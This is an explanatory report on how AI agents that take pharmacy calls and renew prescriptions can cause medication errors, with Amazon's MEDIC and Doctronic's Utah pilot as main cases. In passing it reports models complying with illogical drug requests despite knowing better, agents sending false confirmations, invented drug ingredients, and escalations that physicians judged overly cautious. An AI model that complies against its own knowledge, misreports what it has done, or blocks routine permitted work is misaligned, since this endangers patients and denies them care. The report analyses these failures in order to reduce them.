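Two possible failures illustrate how severity, frequency and ease of detection can differ, though the ratings here are invented. In one, a phone agent mistakes "Klonopin", a seizure medicine, for "clonidine", a blood pressure medicine. This error could be grave but should be rare, and it is fairly easy to catch because the patient's file lists no clonidine. In the other, a cardiologist has lowered a patient's lisinopril from 40 mg to 10 mg, but the agent has access only to the fill record and renews the 40 mg tablets. This error is less severe but more common, and the pharmacist is unlikely to notice it because the new prescription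 matches every earlier one.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard drug name | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Misheard drug name, with nobody checking the file | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Renewal after an unseen dose change | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| The same renewal, when the agent can read the health record | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |

The renewal scores about four times as high as the misheard name, even though the misheard name is more severe. In the other two rows, removing the check on the file nearly triples the score for the misheard name, and giving the agent the health record halves the score for the renewal.

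The standard criticism is that the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Very different risks can also get the same product. A failure that could kill but almost never happens (10 × 1 × 5) scores 50, and so does a common nuisance (2 × 5 × 5). Because the scores are multiplied, a small disagreement between experts can also change the product a lot. If one expert rates the occurrence of misheard names at 3 instead of 2, the product rises from 54 to 81.

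Hospitals' own analyses show that the numbers mean little outside the team that produced them. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists three that scored mistakes in calculating a dose, with products of 60, 115 and 234. Studies in the review also set different thresholds for high risk (65, 150 and 212.5), and one scored severity only up to 5. Many teams therefore act on any failure with a very high severity, whatever its product, which would keep the misheard name on the list.

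An agent can repeat the same error across many patients. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) scores severity for a single event, so an error that affects 1,000 people gets the same severity score as an error that affects one person. A team could score the size of the affected group separately.

FMEA also concentrates on parts that break, but according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts. In the lisinopril renewal, for example, the agent, the fill record and the cardiologist's software may all work as designed, but no part of the system passes the new dose to the agent. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find such interactions, as well as inadequate control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for advanced AI and cites a pilot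 at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents.

### Published hazard analyses of medical agents

Few teams have published analyses of this kind for medical language models. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of systems that summarise medical notes, found that only 20% of the reviewed studies analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

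The closest work to a pharmacy agent is *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025), which covers agents that take a patient's medical history. It uses SHARD, a variant of FMEA that applies a fixed set of keywords to each thing the system should do. For a renewal request, "omission" would point to a request the agent never sends, "commission" to one for a medicine the physician has stopped, "late" to one that arrives after the tablets run out, and "value" to one for the wrong strength. The method needs no incident data, so it can find errors that no person has made.

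Lim and colleagues' analysis produced 40 hazardous scenarios, which they used to test five models in 2,100 simulated conversations. A language model acted as the judge. In a separate trial, it detected 99.9% of the conversations with planted hazards, while clinicians detected 95%. Advani's language model judges did much worse and tended to believe a confident closing message. They had to detect false confirmations, which read just like true ones, whereas a mishandled emergency is visible in the conversation. To catch false confirmations, a pharmacy would do better to compare the agent's messages with the record of requests sent.

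*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMEA to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. Eight experts defined 14 failure modes and replaced the usual scales with five-point ones. Reviewers then used these failure modes and scales to assess 36 summaries. Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, when it was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. This suggests that training and clear definitions can reduce differences between scorers, though the summaries came from only four patients.

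## Wrong drug, wrong strength and wrong directions

Even when a physician chooses the right treatment, the order can change before it reaches the patient. The bottle may hold the wrong drug or strength, or its label may carry the wrong directions. Together, these three errors made up 39% of California's reports in the second half of 2025.

Errors of clinical judgement differ from corrupted orders because the order itself is unsuitable. A prescriber shown the finished bottle would recognise what she ordered after an error of judgement, but not after the order had been corrupted. Teaching materials often blur this distinction. For example, UConn (2025), in a course for pharmacists, lists wrong drug selection, illegible handwriting and drug interactions together as prescribing errors. The distinction matters when checking an agent's work, because a checker can compare a corrupted order with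 the original, while a poor decision has no correct original to compare it with.

### Names that resemble each other

Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that makes people drowsy. A hurried technician can pick up one bottle instead of the other, and studies estimate that wrong-drug errors occur in about one in every thousand orders. An agent that receives a typed name doesn't pick up bottles, so it should make this mistake less often.

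An agent's own confusions are more likely to come from how drug names are built. Lisinopril, ramipril and captopril all end in "-pril" because they belong to the same class of blood pressure medicine. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to made-up beginnings to produce names such as "dimicillin", then asked ten language models about them. The models often described the made-up names as real drugs of the matching class, and some even accepted "tablecillin". Larger models did this more than small ones in the multiple-choice test, so using a larger model may not be enough to fix the problem.

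Models can also rely on name endings with real drugs. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, described antazoline, an antihistamine, as working like naphazoline, a decongestant. Mo and colleagues could measure this reliance closely only in three small open models, because their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. OLMo, the only one whose training text they could search, tended to rely more on endings for drugs that appeared less often in that text, though the correlation was weak. A mix-up within a class is hard to spot, since most of what the agent says will be true. But captopril is usually taken two or three times a day and lisinopril once, so a patient who took lisinopril tablets on captopril's schedule would take two or three times the intended daily dose.

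Most medicines also have a brand name, and some have several. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical test questions and found that this alone could make the models less accurate. Normand and colleagues' model made similar errors with a real patient's medicines, getting the contents of Monomil XL wrong in three different ways.

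An agent can correctly match a brand name to its generic and still go along with a request that treats them as different drugs. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models on drugs drawn from a list of 550, each with one brand and one generic name, and found that the models complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw. A caller might say that her Zestril isn't working and ask for lisinopril as well. Zestril is lisinopril, so an agent that agreed would double her dose.

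### Mishearing on a phone line

A phone agent typically relies on a speech recogniser, a program that turns the caller's voice into text for the language model. Any mistake it makes reaches the model as an ordinary word. An early system, described in *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (2017), caught 98.2% of the drug names mentioned as treatments in conversations between doctors and patients. At that rate, if the misses were spread at random, the system would miss at least one drug for about 9% of callers who listed five. It also transcribed drug names that nobody had said. For example, it turned "Don't pay a penny" into "Don't byetta penny", and Byetta is an injection for diabetes.

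Developers usually report a speech recogniser's word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, but this can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a caller says, "Hello, I am calling because I have nearly run out of my hydroxyzine and I need some more by Friday." If the recogniser transcribes "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", it still gets 19 of the 20 words right. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) also points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another.

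Word error rate can also overstate a speech recogniser's mistakes. *A Spoken Drug Prescription Dataset in French for Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) reports word error rates of 22% to 29% for automatic transcripts of spoken prescriptions, with the highest rate for doctors' speech. Much of the error arose because the human transcribers kept every hesitation and wrote numbers as words, while the recogniser dropped the hesitations and often used digits.

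Behling's alternative counts errors only in a list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Because the list is fixed, results can be compared across speech recognisers. This is a better test for a pharmacy phone line, but the list doesn't cover numbers, so it would miss a "fifteen" heard as "fifty".

An agent can recover from mishearing a drug name if it has something to compare the name with. If the caller's file lists hydroxyzine but not hydralazine, the agent can ask which drug the caller meant. The medication specialist in *Polaris* (2024), a system of cooperating language models that talks to patients, asks for clarification when the patient mispronounces a drug name or the speech recogniser mishears it. The wording of the question matters, because someone who takes hydroxyzine may well say yes to "Did you say hydralazine?" but probably not to "Is this the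 one for your blood pressure?" The check is weakest when both drugs are on the file or when the medicine is new to the patient.

### Misreading a photograph

Patients can photograph a label, and some prescriptions are still handwritten. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models three times each on 200 photographed prescriptions from Indian clinics and compared the results with records made by people. The models scored between 47% (Claude Opus 5) and 58% (GPT-5.6) on the table of medicines, and 76% to 79% on the rest of the sheet. Part of the gap arises because near misses earned credit everywhere except in the medicine table. Newer models have since appeared, and a printed label is easier to read than a doctor's handwriting.

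GPT-5.6 invented an average of one drug or active ingredient per reading. Muse Spark 1.2 had the fewest inventions, at about three for every four readings. Most of these were wrong active ingredients for a drug that was on the sheet. Indian prescriptions usually give only the brand, so the model had to supply the ingredient from memory. A pharmacy can largely avoid this by having the agent look up the brand in a drug database.

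Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that the models left blank between 19% and 24% of the entries that were messy but still readable to a person. The two models that attempted the most of these entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, also filled in the most fields that were empty on the sheet. Somil and colleagues count a blank on readable handwriting as a miss, which is fair in a reading test. In a pharmacy, though, a blank prompts a technician to check the photograph, and a wrong guess may not because it looks the same as a correct reading.

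### Tenfold errors, wrong units and daily for weekly

People make serious mistakes with numbers. The clinicians' website CLOSLER reports that a two-year-old died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point. It also reports that patients took up to 20 times the intended dose of compounded semaglutide, a specially prepared pharmacy version of the diabetes and weight-loss drug.

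An agent could give a patient the wrong dose of semaglutide even if its arithmetic is correct. Patients often measure compounded versions with an insulin syringe, on which 100 units equal 1 ml. A 0.25 mg dose is 5 units if the vial contains 5 mg per ml, but 10 units if it contains 2.5 mg per ml. A patient who asks how many units to draw up may not mention the concentration, and an agent that assumes the wrong one would tell her to draw up twice or half her dose. A misplaced decimal point would be worse, because it makes a dose ten times too large or too small.

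Methotrexate is the standard example of wrong directions. People with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take it once a week. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how typing "take 20 mg by mouth once daily" instead of "once weekly" can make a patient's blood cell counts collapse, and she may die.

Only one of the seven words on that label is wrong, which helps explain why a language model could make the mistake. Mohsen Bayati of Stanford, one of Pais's co-authors, says in the university's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that models "aren't penalized much during their training" for changing weekly to daily. A model learns by predicting text, and "daily" fits the sentence as well as "weekly" does. "Daily" is also far more common on tablet labels, so a model that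 fills a gap with the most common wording will tend to choose it.

### Invented drugs and unsupported doses

An agent may also supply a drug fact that has no source. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) tested whether language models could tell fabricated medicines from real ones. According to Mo and colleagues, the models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs. A misspelt or misheard name on a real list poses the same problem, because the safe response is to say that no such drug exists and ask which drug was meant.

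*A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested models on China's licensing exam for pharmacists. The models did well overall, but several made up drug names, doses or side effects when the questions were obscure or detailed.

A tool that searches the medical literature can still give the wrong dose. OpenEvidence is a search and decision-support service that, according to the company, almost two-thirds of US physicians use. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed existing research on it, then asked it specific questions about drug treatment and checked its answers and its summaries of sources. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose, and that when asked about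 managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

Questions chosen to probe a tool can show that an error occurs but not how often. Other evaluations are more favorable. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover, but sometimes misinterpreted a source it had cited accurately. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by Wisconsin health librarians, says that earlier research had largely overlooked this kind of error. A physician who sees a link to a real paper next to a dose may reasonably assume that the paper supports the dose, and has to open the paper to check.

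### How MEDIC rewrites directions

Amazon Pharmacy's system for label text was designed to prevent a language model from inventing anything. Pais and colleagues call it MEDIC, short for "medication direction copilot". At the pharmacy, a technician types the prescriber's directions in plain language and a pharmacist compares them with the original. If the pharmacist finds a mistake and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy counts a near miss. MEDIC suggests the text to the technician in three stages. With "1 tab PO QD", it would work roughly like this:

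1. Hundreds of fixed rules expand the abbreviations to "1 tablet by mouth once daily".
2. A small language model marks the parts: "1 tablet" is the dose, "by mouth" the route and "once daily" the frequency.
3. Ordinary code adds missing parts from a catalogue of medicines, here the verb "take", and puts everything in a fixed order: "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily".

The language model only labels words already in the directions, so it can't make up a dose. To train it, pharmacy specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions, and the developers recombined the parts into 10,000 artificial ones. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 parts. This test overstates the model's accuracy because the developers built the test directions by the same method as the training ones.

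MEDIC then applies five rules and makes no suggestion if any of these is true:

- a part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet
- a part has more than one value, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night
- there is a dose but no verb, for medicines that need one
- there is no frequency
- there is no dose for a tablet or capsule

These rules blocked roughly one suggestion in five, and they account for MEDIC's lead over its closest rival, a larger model called T5 that Pais and colleagues had trained on 1.5 million past directions. Reviewers checked suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC overall, but about 40% fewer on the prescriptions where the rules did not block MEDIC's suggestion. T5 did worse overall because it also suggested directions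 for the difficult cases. The comparison slightly favours MEDIC because the count leaves out any mistakes technicians make when MEDIC makes no suggestion and they have to type the directions themselves.

The team also tried Claude, a general-purpose model, with up to ten examples in its prompt. Its best version produced 4.38 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many clinically severe ones. One error added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been lethal. ChatGPT4 and Gemini Pro made similar mistakes on a few examples in December 2023, though their answers improved when the researchers gave them details from the medicine catalogue.

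When Amazon Pharmacy started using MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the system it replaced. Technicians also accepted more suggestions and edited them less. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. Near misses also fall if pharmacists start to trust the typed directions and check them less carefully, and Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients that could rule this out.

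MEDIC can also compare a technician's finished text with the prescriber's. In testing, it flagged 95.1% of past near misses, but the researchers say it performed differently in live use, partly because people behave unpredictably.

The general-purpose models in this comparison are several generations old, so the ratios are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The case for the rules doesn't depend on those models, because T5 wrote better directions for ordinary prescriptions but still caused more near misses overall.

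MEDIC handles only electronic prescriptions with a single instruction, which make up over 98% of directions in Amazon Pharmacy's data. Later work covers tasks that MEDIC leaves out. Somil and colleagues' test includes handwriting, and other researchers ask models to review the whole prescription. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese skills competition. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, also from 2026, concludes from earlier research that language models still don't match a pharmacist's expertise.

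### Which errors existing checks would catch

Most of pharmacies' existing defences against these errors compare two things, so they can catch an agent's mistake only if it affects just one of the two.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan when filling the bottle | Staff pick 40 mg tablets for a 10 mg entry | An agent entered 40 mg, so the 40 mg bottle matches |
| Alert for unusual doses | A dose far above the normal range | Warfarin 10 mg for 1 mg, since some patients do take 10 mg |
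| Catalogue of real products | An invented drug, or a strength nobody makes | A real drug with a similar name |
| Capitals in similar names | Staff confuse two names on a screen or shelf | An agent misheard the caller |
| Comparison with the prescriber's text | An agent changed "weekly" to "daily" | The prescriber wrote "daily" |

Barcode scanning at a hospital bedside has the same limit. It compares the medicine with the order, so a medicine that matches a wrong order passes the scan.

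The US malpractice insurer ProAssurance lists a wrong dose of the right drug among the top three allegations in its medication claims, and recommends electronic ordering partly for its alerts. But a dose alert may not stop the methotrexate error. If a physician prescribes eight 2.5 mg tablets once a week and the pharmacy supplies 32 tablets for 28 days, the federal formula gives a daily dose of 2.5 × 32 ÷ 28, or about 2.9 mg.

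If an agent changes only "weekly" to "daily" on a methotrexate label, the quantity and the number of days stay the same. The formula still gives 2.9 mg a day and no alert appears, but the patient takes 20 mg every day until the tablets run out on day four. If the software instead calculates the days from the label, it divides 32 tablets by 8 a day and gets four days. The formula then gives 20 mg a day, seven times as much, and an alert is far more likely. A fixed rule against daily methotrexate would catch the error in both cases.

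Using capitals to distinguish similar drug names is probably the least useful defence against an agent's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration encourages manufacturers to print names such as hydrALAzine and hydrOXYzine this way so that people notice the letters that differ. Even for people, the evidence is mixed. An eye-tracking study found fewer mistakes, but a comparison of 42 children's hospitals over nine years found no significant change after a 2007 recommendation to use the capitals. The researchers did not know when, or whether, each hospital had adopted them. An agent on a phone line never sees the capitals, though they can still help the technician who reads its request.

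Pharmacists also catch errors by noticing that something looks odd and calling the prescriber. *Check Twice, Send Once* (Carleton, 2026) reports that unclear directions and a wrong drug or dose are among the most frequent reasons for these calls to emergency departments. An agent can hide the problem that would prompt a call. Pais and colleagues give the example "500 mg before procedure", which leaves out the number of tablets and how to take them. A model that turns this into "Take one tablet by mouth before procedure" may be right, but if the pharmacy stocks 250 mg tablets, the patient gets half the dose, and the pharmacist sees a clear, complete label with no reason to call.

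## Renewing a prescription that should have been changed or stopped

An agent can copy every detail of an old prescription correctly and still make a serious mistake if the prescription no longer suits the patient. Whoever renews a prescription needs to know what has happened to the patient since a clinician last decided to prescribe the drug, and an agent may have few ways of finding out.

### Kinds of renewal error

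A renewal error is renewing a prescription that a fully informed prescriber would have changed or refused, or refusing or delaying a renewal that the same prescriber would have granted. A covering physician who renews lisinopril without knowing that a cardiologist stopped it has made a renewal error, even if the decision was reasonable given what the physician knew.

| Error | Example | Where the warning is |
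|---|---|---|
| Continuing a stopped drug | A cardiologist replaces lisinopril with sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine that patients must not take with it, and the patient renews the lisinopril too | The cardiologist's note, and the fill record once a pharmacy has dispensed the new drug |
| Outdated dose | A physician tells a patient to halve her metoprolol tablets because her pulse is slow, but the label still says one tablet | The physician's note, and the patient |
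| Duplicate | A patient who gets omeprazole from one clinic renews pantoprazole from another, though both reduce stomach acid in the same way | The fill record, unless she buys one without a prescription |
| Overdue blood test | Nobody has checked the potassium of a patient on spironolactone for two years | The health record |
| New condition or pregnancy | A woman on lisinopril becomes pregnant, and the drug can injure the fetus | The patient, and perhaps the health record |
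| Needed medicine refused or delayed | Software can't read a worn label and turns away a man who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke | The patient, who runs out |

A blood test can also be up to date and still hide an error, if the result was abnormal and nobody acted on it.

### How often clinicians and pharmacies make them

Good figures are scarce, and California's reports leave out unsuitable renewals. In its May memorandum on the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites research in which pharmacists frequently found discrepancies in the medicines of patients moving between hospitals, emergency departments, primary care and community pharmacies. It also cites a link between discrepancies and emergency clinicians' reliance on fill data or the patient's own account, especially for patients who take many medicines. But a discrepancy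 may be harmless, and neither finding gives an error rate for renewals.

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that many patients' medical history or situation has changed when he sees them after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said, in remarks that Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reproduces. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that renewals are often more complex than they first appear, and may require a look at laboratory tests, other illnesses and how reliably the patient takes the medicine. Neither Smith nor the College said how often this happens, and a changed situation doesn't always call for a changed prescription.

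In the pilot of Doctronic's agent, the reviewing physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for 9% of the renewals the agent recommended, according to *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, a news item from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists. Wanting more information is different from finding an error. There is also no matching figure for physicians who renew in the ordinary way, so we can't tell from the 9% whether the agent does better or worse than they do.

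### Doctronic's workflow, step by step

Doctronic's agent has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, under an agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with the company in October 2025. It may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. When a patient needs a lower dose or a different drug, the best the agent can do is pass the case to a physician.

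Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril 10 mg has used her last refill and turns to Doctronic. She creates a free account, and an outside company such as ID.me verifies her identity to a federal standard. This protects against renewing a medicine for the wrong person and stops anyone from collecting several supplies through several accounts. The check doesn't show whether she should still take lisinopril. She could also get a duplicate supply if her clinic renews the same prescription that day, because the check covers only Doctronic accounts.

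She then photographs an old prescription label or the bottle. Doctronic's software matches the name on it to her identity and reads the drug and dose. The photograph proves that a clinician once prescribed lisinopril for her, but the bottle of a stopped drug looks like the bottle of a current one, and the agreement sets no limit on the label's age. An outdated dose can also pass this check.

The photograph can also cause the opposite error. If the software can't read the details or match the name, it shows the patient a message that Doctronic is unable to help and an email address for technical support. The agreement lets patients ask for a physician at any point, but a patient with a worn label could lose several days by writing to technical support instead.

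Next, Doctronic queries Surescripts for her most recent prescription. If it finds a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a Utah physician takes over the case. This should catch most outdated doses, as long as the change led to a new prescription. If her physician told her to cut the tablets in half, the fill record still shows the old dose. It also shows nothing new if the cardiologist stopped lisinopril without replacing it. The record might show a gap, such as no lisinopril fills since March, but the agreement doesn't specify how the agent should interpret one.

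The longest step is an interview in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests that the drug calls for
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Nearly all of this depends on what the patient knows and chooses to say. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so unless she measures it at home she can't tell whether lisinopril is working. As a commentator in Drug Topics (2026) points out, a pharmacist can measure her blood pressure but the agent can't. If she says she has had blood tests, the agent still doesn't learn that her potassium was too high. She also wants her tablets, which gives her a reason to keep her answers short and reassuring. In Vatanparvar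 and colleagues' tests, agents were worst at judging urgency when patients were terse or stoic.

The interview still has advantages over how many clinics work. A clinician clearing a queue of requests may never ask whether a patient is pregnant, but patients will often say so if asked directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received anecdotal feedback that the system sometimes takes a more thorough history.

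Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* reports that software from First Databank screens for interactions, allergies and contraindications. Such software can check lisinopril only against the conditions and medicines someone has entered, so it raises no alert for a diagnosis the patient leaves out.

Finally, the agent applies clinical guidelines to what it has gathered, and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It could misapply a guideline, or assume she has no allergies when her allergy list failed to load. Even an agent that reasons perfectly will renew a stopped drug if the earlier steps didn't show that someone had stopped it.

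The pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician, but to the pharmacist it looks the same as every earlier fill. Ontario requires pharmacists who renew a prescription to inform the clinician who first prescribed the drug, but the agreement includes no such step. The cardiologist who stopped the lisinopril may therefore never learn that the patient has started it again.

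### A diagnosis that appears only in the health record

A 29-year-old man has taken sertraline for depression for a year. Sertraline is an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor), a common type of antidepressant, and Doctronic's formulary includes five SSRIs. In September a psychiatrist diagnoses him with bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of mania as well as depression. The psychiatrist records the diagnosis and plans to change his treatment at the next appointment, but the patient misses it. In November he runs out of tablets.

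The diagnosis matters because antidepressants can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder, particularly those not also taking a mood stabiliser. The Utah office's memorandum gives this combination as an example of what a health record can show.

The patient's identity and prescription label are in order. The fill record shows regular supplies of sertraline 50 mg and nothing newer, because the psychiatrist hasn't prescribed anything yet. In the interview he says he takes the tablets for depression, which is what his family doctor told him. When the agent asks whether they are working, he says he has never had so much energy. That could be an early sign of mania, but in answer to that question it sounds as if the sertraline is working.

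The agent could still catch the problem at two points in the interview. When it asks about recent changes in his health, he might mention the psychiatrist, unless he rejects the diagnosis, wants to keep it private, or sees no connection with his tablets. The review of symptoms could also include sleep, since people in a manic period often sleep very little without feeling tired, but the agreement doesn't specify which symptoms the agent must ask about for each drug.

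If neither question reveals the problem, the agent can approve another 90 days of sertraline. If the agent could read the health record, a simple rule could detect that a patient with a bipolar diagnosis is prescribed an SSRI and send the case to a physician.

Refusing the renewal outright would be a mistake too. Stopping an SSRI suddenly can cause dizziness and irritability, and his depression may return. Some people with bipolar disorder take an SSRI with a mood stabiliser on a psychiatrist's advice. A careful physician would probably call the psychiatrist and, if needed, prescribe a few weeks' supply in the meantime.

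Access to a health record might not have been enough either. If the psychiatrist and the family doctor use systems that don't exchange data, an agent that retrieved only the family doctor's record would see that the man has depression and takes sertraline. A covering clinician at the family doctor's office would see the same information.

### Harm from interrupted treatment

Many drugs on Doctronic's formulary are risky to stop abruptly. People with heart disease who suddenly stop metoprolol can have chest pain or a heart attack. People with an irregular heartbeat who run out of apixaban lose its protection against stroke within a day or two. Someone who has taken prednisone for months and stops overnight may become seriously ill, because the body has cut back its own production of a similar hormone. By contrast, going a few days without a cholesterol tablet matters very little.

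The Utah office argues any safety analysis has to count the harm from missed medicines. It cites an estimate linking them to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, gives the same number of deaths in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, in which he includes having no refills left and being unable to afford the medicine.

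Taken at face value, these figures imply 37,500 deaths (30% of 125,000). A renewal service could prevent only some of them, because it doesn't lower drug prices and many patients who run out get a renewal elsewhere. Most of the remaining 70% presumably involves people who have the medicine, or could easily get it, and don't take it. In a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, Gerke and colleagues question whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem.

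Physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up on other health problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and automated renewal may remove that prompt. To preserve it, the agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, in person or by telehealth, but doesn't give the number.

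An agent that refers too many cases will delay some renewals unnecessarily. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians judged 31% of the agent's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. Unless the agent also got better information, it would probably approve more unsuitable renewals too.

### The dispute over access to health records

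In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, citing the risks of automatically renewing medicines that can have side effects or interactions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state declined, noting in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also described the agent's assessment as mirroring human clinical decision-making.

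Critics had also objected that the agent lacked access to a full health record. The Utah office's memorandum, which followed in May, sets out three possible responses:

- **Require access.** Doctronic could renew only if it can retrieve the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform.
- **Encourage access.** Doctronic would have to recommend these options, and record the reason when a patient declines.
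- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended encouragement. It accepts that a health record improves decisions that depend on test results or an examination. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. An emergency physician without records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but the agent can do neither.

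It stops short of a requirement partly because ordinary renewals involve little review. Besides the queues in primary care, it cites telehealth companies, which renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see, and the emergency refills that most states let pharmacists give from the dispensing history alone. A requirement would hold Doctronic to a standard that many of its human competitors don't meet.

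The comparison with telehealth companies is fair, but the others are weaker. An emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap, while Doctronic's renewals can replace the prescriber's for months. A clinician with a queue of requests may not look at the latest blood test, but can do so when a request seems odd. If ordinary renewals involve equally little checking, that shows only that the agent is no worse, since nobody has established how safe ordinary renewals are.

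The office also worries that a requirement would shut people out. It cites estimates that 9.7% of US adults in a federal survey, about 25% in another national survey, and 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But under the office's own version of the requirement, these people could still use Doctronic by accepting the free appointment. The requirement would exclude only people who decline the appointment and whose records Doctronic can't retrieve, and the office doesn't estimate how many there are.

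The appointment would not always reveal the missing information either. A physician on a video call would also depend on what the man with bipolar disorder chose to mention, but might notice how fast he was talking. For another patient, the physician could order a blood test.

### Does the formulary leave out drugs that need blood tests?

The office expects a requirement to add little safety, mainly because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a health record matters most. According to the memorandum, the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Medical Economics (2026) had reported the laboratory exclusion in January.

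The signed agreement doesn't bear this out. The only type of drug it explicitly excludes is controlled substances, and its list of 192 drugs includes several that physicians routinely monitor with blood tests:

| Drug on the formulary | Main use | Usual blood test | Risk if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | Underactive thyroid | Thyroid hormones | Too high a dose can cause an irregular heartbeat and bone loss |
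| Spironolactone | Heart failure, high blood pressure | Potassium and kidney function | High potassium can stop the heart |
| Sacubitril-valsartan | Heart failure | Potassium and kidney function | High potassium, kidney injury |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Sodium, potassium and kidney function | Low sodium or potassium |
| Metformin | Diabetes | Kidney function | The drug can build up if the kidneys fail |

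Lisinopril, which needs its own blood test, is also on the list. The list may have changed since the parties signed it, but in November 2026 Nonalgorithmic still named levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan as medicines on it that need blood tests.

The agreement and the memorandum both imply that some of these drugs need monitoring. Doctronic asks patients whether they have completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", which would serve little purpose if no drug on the list required them. The memorandum describes kidney function tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, five of which are on the formulary. A few pages after relying on the exclusion, the office proposes that Doctronic should have blood results on file for chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots, which for those four drugs is close to the requirement it rejected.

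The formulary does not include warfarin, lithium, digoxin or methotrexate, which need especially close monitoring. A patient who has been stable on levothyroxine for years usually needs a blood test only about once a year, so a single 90-day renewal without one adds little risk. The risk grows if the patient keeps renewing and nobody orders the test.

Spironolactone is more worrying, because potassium can rise within weeks if a patient's kidneys get worse or a physician adds another drug that raises it, such as lisinopril. Interaction software should flag the pair, but many people with heart failure take both on purpose, and whether the combination is safe for a particular patient depends on her potassium level. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that a system that looked at each prescription in isolation had the same limit, because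 some dosing decisions can't be settled without laboratory values.

The record is useful for more than blood test results. The man with bipolar disorder needed no blood test for his sertraline, and the formulary's design did not protect him.

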